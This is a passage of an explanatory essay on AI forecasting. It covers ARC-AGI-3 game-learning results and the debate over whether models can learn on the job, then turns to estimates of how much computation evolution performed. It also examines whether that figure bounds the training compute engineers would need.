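ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to that test. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recruited 458 members of the public and gave them one attempt at each game they saw. Each game was beaten by at least two people. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so long trial and error leads to a low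 score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the test, compares these first attempts with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and the difference is the number of extra actions it takes to learn them.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By July, the best verified score had risen to 7.78%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under different conditions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

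The two conditions differed in what the model could remember. In the standard version, it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed long conversations so that they still fit. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on similar settings. Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public games from older models without changing any parameters. Their software made the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Their result is less reliable than GPT-6 Astra's because developers can study the public games in advance. But it suggests that some of the models' apparent inability to learn came from software that gave them poor ways to remember and test ideas.

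These results count against Cotra's explanation of why models in 2020 couldn't learn new games, at least if she meant that they would need dedicated training on millions of years of play. They are weaker evidence about learning over months. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so a typical game took them about ten minutes. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The score counts only actions, so long computation between moves doesn't lower it. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

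We also can't tell from the scores how the model acquired its ability. GPT-3's in-context learning came from next-word prediction, but by 2025 companies were also using a great deal of reinforcement learning, and GPT-6 Astra may have practised on many kinds of game. If so, its training horizon was longer than one word, but still far shorter than episodes lasting subjective years.

### Can models learn on the job?

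The argument about human-like learning returned in late 2025, when models could pass hard exams but had replaced few workers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory can't build a new training set for each way of preparing slides and for each of the hundred other small judgments in a working day. People are useful because they can learn such things from a few comments and a little practice.

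Patel also noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this practice would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they couldn't.

One reply is that it makes sense to teach an AI a skill once and give every user a copy, even if each copy could learn the skill alone. Patel accepted this for common tools but thought that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Another reply is that companies only need to train an AI that is good at AI research, and it can then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers had worked on without success for most of a century.

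His answer to the second reply is weaker. Researchers can design a system with abilities they lack, as the engineers behind chess programs did. The spending on practice environments is also weak evidence of how far away learning on the job is. A company would buy them if it were ten years away, but also if it were two years away and customers wanted help with Excel now.

A week earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, had suggested a deeper cause. He said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models are dramatically worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well would probably have the better career.

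Sutskever thought evolution might explain the difference for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because they already see so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and neither existed for most of that time. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning, not just inherited knowledge.

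Sutskever's view is partly compatible with Cotra's argument, since evolution could have produced the general method too. They differ on whether researchers can find it directly. Cotra expected that researchers would have to search for it with gradient descent, perhaps through very long episodes. Sutskever thinks there is a principle that people can discover. He told Patel that he had opinions about it but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't yet judge the idea. If he is right, training might need neither long episodes nor much more computation. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make human learning harder to match.

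In the simplest reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function lets it learn sooner by estimating how well things are going along the way. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suggested that emotions do a similar job in people, so they don't have to wait for results. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

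If evolution supplied people with these early signals, its slow feedback produced them once, and individuals don't have to repeat the process. Engineers would then need another source of the same signals for AI models. Sutskever thought that models might absorb them from human writing, though he wasn't sure. If so, a model could learn from a bad business decision when the warning signs appear, without waiting for the bankruptcy. Otherwise, it may have to learn from the failures of a great many simulated businesses.

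Neither man thought the missing ability required training on the scale of evolution. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release a first version of learning on the job within a year, and thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and later models gradually improved. The ARC-AGI-3 results, which came after his essay, are an impressive improvement in learning within one session, but an employee also has to combine lessons from many sessions and decide months later which still apply.

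Sutskever expected AI systems to do part of their learning at work, like a bright fifteen-year-old who still has to train as a doctor or a programmer. Companies then wouldn't have to simulate years of work before releasing a model, because its copies would do real work and send back what they learned. A thousand copies could collect a thousand years of experience in one year. That would be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but a learner as inefficient as AlphaStar would need 400,000 copies. Patel also expected diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would probably see little that the others had missed. Adding copies also wouldn't reveal the outcome of a two-year project in less than two years.

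## How much computation did evolution perform?

Evolution is the only process known to have produced a learner as capable as a person. Nobody knows how long an AI's training episodes would have to be to produce another, but forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation evolution used. They have based their estimates on the number of animals, the number of neurons, and the amount of solar energy that reaches the Earth.

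Animals' nerve cells work by exchanging chemicals and electrical signals, so an estimate of evolution's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) is an estimate of how many operations a computer would need to imitate them. The estimate depends much more on how closely the computer has to imitate the cells than on the number of animals or years.

### Counting animals

Cotra multiplied three numbers:

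10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first number is the time since the earliest neurons. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that neurons appeared around when animals split off from other complex life. An online database of evolutionary history dates that split to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. In the same passage she calls the period about a billion years, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Without rounding, these figures would make the total about two or three times as large.

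The second number is the population alive at any one time. Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms that live almost everywhere, as a stand-in for the typical animal. She took the middle of a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes from a blog post on wild animal populations.

The third number is how much computation one worm performs per second. Cotra cites a count of about 7,500 synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode. Assuming roughly one operation per synapse per second gives about 10^4 FLOP/s.

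Nematodes dominate the estimate of evolution's computation because there are so many of them. By Cotra's figures, one human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 100 billion nematodes, but there are about 140 billion nematodes for every person. In total, the nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s performed by the seven billion people in her calculation.

The comparison is much more lopsided over evolutionary history, because humans did not exist for most of it and were very few for most of the rest. Before agriculture, there were fewer than ten million people, whose brains together would have performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Over 300,000 years, a human population of that size would perform about 10^35 FLOP, one-millionth of Cotra's estimate.

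She describes the animals in her count as our ancestors, but the count covers a population the size of all living nematodes, and most of those animals would have left no human descendants. Her figure is closer to the total computation that animal nervous systems performed while evolution was producing people.

More recent data support Cotra's nematode population figure. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) describes a 2019 study that estimated there are 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils. Counting only these would lower her total to about 4 × 10^40 FLOP, but nematodes also live in deeper soil and on the seabed. The soil estimate is uncertain, because the global database behind such work lacks a lot of data from the tropics (Braley and Wang, 2024, *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for soil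 nematode abundance*).

The estimated number of synapses has hardly changed either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives *C. elegans* about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, and using that synapse count would lower the total by 17%.

Insects are a bigger problem for the estimate. Cotra found that the animals with the fewest neurons and those with the largest brains performed similar amounts of computation, but the animals in between may perform more than both. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts a fruit fly's brain at about 10^9 FLOP/s, based on the number of neurons, the synapses per neuron and how often the neurons fire. If all of the around 10^19 living insects had brains like a fruit fly's, they would perform 10^28 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as the nematodes. Over the 400 million years or so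 that insects have existed, that would total roughly 10^44 FLOP.

That is probably too high, because many insects are much smaller than fruit flies and may have only a few thousand neurons. But even with an average of 3,000 neurons, each as active as a fly's, insects would still perform about 30 times as much computation as nematodes. Part of this gap may come from the two estimates treating synapses differently, since Cotra allowed each worm synapse only about one operation per second. Insects are probably not a rounding error, although Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective that it was correct to treat all animals other than nematodes as one.

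### Counting neurons

Eight years before Cotra's draft, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how powerful a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of intelligence. Testing program variants usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain plausibly means running it while it develops and learns. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons rather than organisms. This excludes the roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes, which have no neurons.

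They began with 10^19 insects and gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which they knew was generous. They multiplied the resulting 10^24 neurons by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), which gave 10^25 neurons alive at a time. They didn't mention nematodes, but 10^21 worms with 300 neurons each would add only 3%.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the model:

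- The simplest models of single neurons take about 1,000 FLOP/s. A typical one adds up the incoming signals and fires when the sum reaches a threshold.
- A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how electrically charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s.
- Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that, or up to about 10^10 FLOP/s.
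- Models that treat groups of neurons as single units can take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simplest single-neuron models, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. The computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

They reported a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range is right, since the most detailed models give 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44. But the least demanding models, at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, give 10^34. Getting 10^31 would require a model that uses a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron, and the paper describes no such model. The low end therefore appears to be too low by three orders of magnitude.

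The correction supports their conclusion that another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would not close the gap. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest computer would reach almost 10^31 FLOP/s after a century, which is very close to their published low end. It would need another 20 years to reach the corrected one.

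These figures are speeds in FLOP per second, while Cotra's 10^41 is a total in FLOP. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so running for a year at the corrected speeds would take about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Without the correction, the low end would be 3 × 10^38. The total doesn't depend on the replay lasting one year, because a computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed.

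The corrected low end is only three times Cotra's estimate, but this is partly a coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom counted far more neurons but, at the low end, assumed much less computation for each one. Cotra's figures imply about 30 FLOP/s per neuron for a worm and about 10,000 for a person. If every neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's count required as much computation as Cotra's human neurons, the total would be 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

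### Counting energy

The third method uses the energy available to life to set a ceiling on evolution's computation, so it doesn't require a count of animals. Computation takes energy, and nearly all the energy available to life comes from the Sun. The forecaster Ege Erdil described such a ceiling in a question on the forum LessWrong, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*.

The calculation relies on Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the memory is now more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder to fall, so the computer has to release some heat into its surroundings. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is:

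k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, as *Bits per Joule* notes. Operations that erase nothing could in theory use less energy than this, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

Real computers use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts that minimum at about 10^-19 joules for a typical 32-bit floating-point operation. Current chips use about 10^-11 joules, or 100 million times as much.

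The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates nearly all of it back into space. Erdil started with a temperature of 3 K, roughly that of deep space, where erasing a bit could cost as little as 3 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing the energy by this cost gives about 10^47 bit erasures per year. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list the corrections that he then made:

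- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two to three orders of magnitude.
- Physical systems don't run at Landauer's limit, which removes another four to five.
- Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution, which removes two to three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K rather than 3 K, which removes two.

The corrections add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on about 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Using the smallest value for every correction would give a total of 10^46 FLOP, and using the largest would give 10^43.

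He meant this as a safe upper limit, so it doesn't contradict a lower estimate based on nervous systems. The limit is generous because it would require the Earth to perform about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule of sunlight, more than twice what current chips could perform if all the sunlight powered them. Cotra's estimate implies about 10^8 FLOP per joule.

One commenter on Erdil's question objected to comparing brains with Landauer's limit, arguing that reliable switching takes about 50 times the minimum energy and that real computers and brains also lose a lot of energy in their wiring. If so, evolution may not have been able to get much closer to the limit. This would explain Erdil's second correction, but the correction would still apply because the energy is lost either way.

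In a 2023 mentorship project, Ahuja and Schmidt sought a tighter limit by replacing Landauer's limit with the computational efficiency of people. A person's body uses about 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP uses 10^-13 joules of the body's energy, or 2 × 10^-14 joules of the brain's. Ahuja and Schmidt reasoned that an average joule of sunlight must produce less computation than an average joule used by a person, since much sunlight is reflected or warms the air. Multiplying the total energy in sunlight by a person's FLOP per joule should therefore give an upper limit.

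Their upper limits were 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body-based method and 6 × 10^40 for the brain-based one. Both are below Cotra's 10^41, and they suggested that people who accepted the method could lower the evolution anchor to 2 × 10^40.

But these figures seem to include less than a year's sunlight. Besides the upper limits, Ahuja and Schmidt gave best guesses of 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP for the body and 8.7 × 10^37 for the brain. At the energies per FLOP given above, both correspond to about 1.8 × 10^24 joules. The Earth receives more than twice that in one year, and about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Their calculation with Landauer's limit suggests the same mistake, because its upper limit of 6 × 10^46 is close to the number of erasures that Erdil had calculated for a single year.

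Ahuja and Schmidt wrote that they were using a billion years of energy, and they described no step that would reduce that by a factor of two billion. They published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. With a billion years of sunlight and a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, their method gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP for the body and 2 × 10^47 FLOP for the brain. Their published upper limits are several hundred times higher than their best guesses, and the same correction would raise the limits to around 10^50 FLOP. The method therefore provides no reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

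These limits are also very loose, because they treat all the sunlight that reaches the Earth as if people had eaten it. If only one joule in 10,000 became food for animals, the body-based figure would fall to 4 × 10^42 FLOP. It would fall further if most animals used a smaller share of their energy on their nervous systems than people do.

The share also depends on what counts as computation. Cells process information when they copy DNA or respond to a chemical, even in organisms without neurons. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, counts this processing and says that the biosphere, which runs on sunlight, performs orders of magnitude more computation per unit of energy than supercomputers do. By that definition, evolution could have performed far more than Erdil's 10^45. Cotra's count leaves out the chemistry, although she noted that for early animals with very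 few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### Comparing the results

The table gives the published figures next to totals recomputed from the same inputs. For Ahuja and Schmidt, the recomputed totals use a billion years of sunlight and 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain.

| Method | Published figure | Recomputed total | Input with the largest effect |
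|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: nematodes | 10^41 FLOP | 2 × 10^41 FLOP | Computation per animal |
| Shulman and Bostrom: cheapest neuron models | 10^31 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | Cost per neuron |
| Shulman and Bostrom: most detailed neuron models | 10^44 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^51 FLOP | Cost per neuron |
| Erdil: sunlight and Landauer's limit | 10^45 FLOP | 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP | Efficiency and share of energy used for computing |
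| Ahuja and Schmidt: energy use of the body | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 4 × 10^46 FLOP | Share of energy used for computing |
| Ahuja and Schmidt: energy use of the brain | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^47 FLOP | Share of energy used for computing |

Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's draft is 10^41. He may have had Erdil's estimate in mind, which is also 10^45. But the nematode count he goes on to describe is Cotra's, which leads to 10^41.

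Cotra's figure is at the bottom of the recomputed range. It may not be too low, because the energy figures are upper bounds and the most detailed neuron models may include much that is irrelevant to intelligence. But none of the other methods, once corrected, supports a figure below 10^41. Cotra wrote that she hadn't investigated her inputs very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them. None of these totals accounts for the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck, or the ways engineers could be less wasteful than evolution.

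Uncertainty about time and animal numbers has relatively little effect on Cotra's total. Uncertainty about when the first neurons appeared changes it by a factor of two or three, and the range she considered for nematode numbers changes it by a factor of ten in either direction. Adding insects could raise it by as much as a thousandfold, but mainly because an insect's brain is much larger than a nematode's.

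The amount of computation assumed per neuron matters far more. In Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, it accounts for the entire ten-order-of-magnitude gap between the lowest and highest totals. Cotra's total would rise to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP if a worm's 300 neurons were simulated with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, because each worm would then need 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s instead of 10^4. For a fruit fly, *The case for emulating insect brains* estimates that including the computation inside individual neurons raises the requirement from 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly more than Cotra's central estimate for a human brain.

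It would be inconsistent to model neurons in such detail for worms and flies but not for people. The human figure is just as uncertain. Cotra took it from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Ahuja and Schmidt note that its estimates range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a software copy of a brain needs, a question Zanichelli and colleagues call central for researchers who want to make one. Besides neurons and synapses, a faithful copy might need the supporting cells around them, the chemicals that adjust their activity, or particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting complete data on small animals such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, then testing which details a working copy can do without.

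Even a successful copy of the worm might not give forecasters the estimate of computation that matters for AI. Zanichelli and colleagues want a model that behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. Forecasters would need to know how little computation a different kind of program could use to learn and act as well as the worm does, which could be much less than the copy needs.

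## Is evolution's computation an upper limit on what engineers would need?

Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error. Engineers can also plan, study brains and measure their progress, so it seems they should need no more computation than evolution used, or about 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. Many forecasters therefore treat this figure as an upper limit on the computation needed to train transformative AI, even if they expect the actual amount to be far lower.

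Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In the literal version, engineers could rerun evolution inside a computer if other methods failed. In the looser version, evolution's success only suggests that intelligence isn't extremely hard to design, and engineers would find their own way to do it. The looser version doesn't include an estimate of the computation required, and it needs separate evidence that engineers are good at finding new methods.

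The literal version fails if rerunning evolution would take much more than 10^41 FLOP. It could take that much if Cotra's count leaves out something that engineers would have to simulate, or if evolution succeeded on Earth through extraordinary luck.

### The cost of simulating a world

Cotra counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that this leaves out the environment, since a brain can't evolve without something to sense and act on. Evolution took place in the real world, but engineers would have to compute a substitute. Sempere's examples of possible substitutes were the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the whole Earth as detailed as current simulations of the atmosphere.

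Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation it would take to run the necessary hardware for a billion years. A computer that can run Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, for a total of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A computer used for atmospheric simulation performs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, for a total of 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals should be about three times higher, because a billion years has 3 × 10^16 seconds and they used 10^16. But the atmospheric simulation simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so a billion years would take only about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. All of these amounts are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

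Both examples assume that one computer is enough for the whole world, which would have to hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own Minecraft-grade computer, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's estimate. The total would be much lower if the animals could share computers. If simulating the world took as much computation as all the nervous systems in it, 10^25 FLOP/s, the total would be only double Cotra's estimate. That rate would be enough for one Minecraft-grade computer per 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, including the oceans, but it would provide only 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings.

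Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only the detail that animals can perceive, which is very little for a worm with 300 neurons. But they noted that microbes and other species may have strongly influenced the evolution of human intelligence without becoming intelligent themselves.

A simulation that had to include individual atoms would need vastly more compute. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who reasoned that evolution changes DNA, so a true upper limit should include molecules. The blogger assumed 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. Even this is probably far too low for a real molecular simulation, which usually advances about 10^-15 seconds per step. At one FLOP per atom per step, the total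 would be 10^75 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. Engineers want abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, and could design a much simpler world that rewards these abilities. They could also test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that repeating important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

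These replies reduce the computation required, but they also weaken the literal version of the argument. Intelligence evolved in a world with real chemistry and weather, but nobody has shown that it can evolve in a world like Minecraft. Engineers who simplify the world are relying on their own judgment about which parts of it mattered, so evolution's success no longer guarantees that they would succeed.

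Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's draft, made a similar point about brains. Rerunning evolution would require a set of possible designs to search, and that set would have to include something like a human brain. Lin thought that evolution had searched a much larger space of designs than the neural networks of 2020 offer, and that nobody knew how to specify it. In a brain, signals travel in loops as well as forwards and the wiring changes over a lifetime, whereas most artificial networks keep the same layout throughout training. If the available designs can't support human-like intelligence, using 10^41 FLOP to search them won't find it.

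Lin suggested setting an upper limit by calculating the computation needed to try every design in the space. For genomes, at least, this limit would be too high to be useful. A genome of 750 megabytes can take about 10^1,800,000,000 different forms, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that only 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Evolution must have succeeded because small changes to a working animal often produce another working animal, so it could improve brains gradually. Engineers would need a way of describing brains that has the same property.

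### Was evolution lucky?

Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in a trillion planets with life. Its inhabitants would see that evolution had produced them with one planet's resources. They might conclude that 10^41 FLOP is enough, although a rerun with that much computation would almost certainly fail. This is an observation selection effect, because every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely it was. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter warned biologists that ignoring such effects could lead them to misread the evolutionary record.

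Shulman and Bostrom examine how much we can learn from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The answer depends on an unsettled question in probability, which they illustrate with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

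According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who exists in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails.

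Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so you should start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely. Learning your room number then cancels this advantage, making heads and tails equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because all intelligent beings would find that they had evolved in either case. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it is fairly easy, because there would then be far more observers like us. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets in the hard scenario, self-indication favours the easy scenario by a factor of about 10^1000. Ordinary evidence could hardly ever outweigh that, which makes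 many people suspicious of the assumption. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like them should be certain that it does.

People who prefer self-sampling have to look at the details of evolutionary history. Abilities that evolved more than once are useful evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that they evolved once, in our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from a primitive nervous system doesn't take extraordinary luck.

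It doesn't rule out luck before or after that stage. Nervous systems may have evolved only once among the ancestors of these animals, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Crow intelligence may work in a way that can't develop much further, much as a chess program can't easily become good at anything else.

### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Shulman and Bostrom take an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks take far longer than an hour on average, so hardly anyone succeeds, and we hear only about those who do. In the successful attempts, the hard locks each take about the same time, roughly 12 to 20 minutes. A lock that takes a million years on average looks no harder than one that takes ten hours. The time left at the end is also about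 as long as the time spent on one hard lock.

The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. If evolution had needed hundreds of hard steps, we would expect to have evolved much closer to the end of this period. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21% of planets like ours that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. With a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have. We can therefore use the timing to limit the number of hard steps, but not to determine how hard each one was.

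Ege Erdil raised this problem for Cotra's estimate in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The obvious correction is to multiply evolution's computation by the number of planets where it failed for every one where it succeeded. But a commenter replied that one search run N times as long is usually much more useful than N separate searches.

If evolution needs N hard steps in a row, its chance of finishing in time T is roughly proportional to T^N, as long as that chance is small. With ten hard steps, running for 100 times as long makes success about 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely. To get the same improvement from separate runs of the original length, engineers would have to simulate about 10^20 planets.

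Erdil combined this with Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise and spread through space, which suggests a success rate of about one in 10^20 planets. To make success likely, engineers would have to run evolution for about 10^(20/N) times as long. The table shows how this would change Cotra's estimate.

| Hard steps | Increase in running time | Corrected evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |
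| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 FLOP |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson's plausible range is three to twelve hard steps, and they summarise Erdil's correction as zero to six orders of magnitude. The first two rows show how much this summary depends on excluding very small numbers of steps. The correction is also subject to all the uncertainty in Hanson's model of alien civilisations.

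The zero comes from another of Erdil's arguments. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but our ancestors may have acquired the abilities that matter most for general intelligence within the last ten million years, which seems too fast for a hard step. Luck at earlier stages, such as the origin of life, wouldn't add to the computation engineers would need, because they don't have to repeat those stages.

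*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a way in which recent luck could still have mattered. Suppose that human intelligence has one part that natural selection can improve gradually and another that is extremely unlikely to appear. Our ancestors could have relied on a crude version of the second part for a very long time, until the real one appeared by chance. Intelligence would then have improved rapidly, and the fossils would show a sudden rise. This is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion, since they infer only that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So the speed of recent evolution doesn't prove that there was no recent luck to correct for, though there may have been none.

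### How wasteful was evolution?

There are also strong reasons to expect engineers to need much less computation than evolution did. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and intelligence often didn't help with that. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it can benefit from learning. Much of the selection was also for traits that engineers don't need, such as immune systems that could keep up with new parasites.

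Shulman and Bostrom list other kinds of waste that engineers could easily avoid. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers, and it can get stuck with a design that works fairly well but can't be improved by small changes. Engineers could leave out the fatal mutations, notice when progress has stopped and set gradually harder intelligence tests.

Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than necessary, because food and space determined their size. Her estimate includes 10^21 worms alive at a time. A population of one million animals, each with a brain as powerful as a person's, would use about 10^37 FLOP over the same period, or one ten-thousandth as much. But a smaller population produces fewer rare mutations, and its members face fewer kinds of rivals and predators.

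She also points out that survival is a noisy test of ability, while engineers could test the ability they want directly and repeat the test until the result is clear.

Gradient descent also gets much more information from a few runs of a network than natural selection gets from an animal's life. Suppose engineers want to know how to adjust each of a network's billion parameters. If they changed the parameters one at a time and ran the network after each change, they would need a billion runs. The standard method of calculating gradients provides all billion answers with about as much computation as three runs. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves.

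This doesn't mean that gradient descent is a billion times more efficient than natural selection. Selection tests many mutations at once, and sexual reproduction can combine useful ones from different animals. Gradients also become less reliable when rewards are rare or late, and evolution strategies did better on the longest Sudoku puzzles that Zheng and colleagues tried.

Shulman and Bostrom did not estimate the total saving, writing only that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last figure is absurdly low, since by her estimate a single human brain performs that much computation in ten seconds. But Shulman and Bostrom also considered more detailed models of neurons. The most detailed ones bring the total to about 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce that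 to 3 × 10^26.

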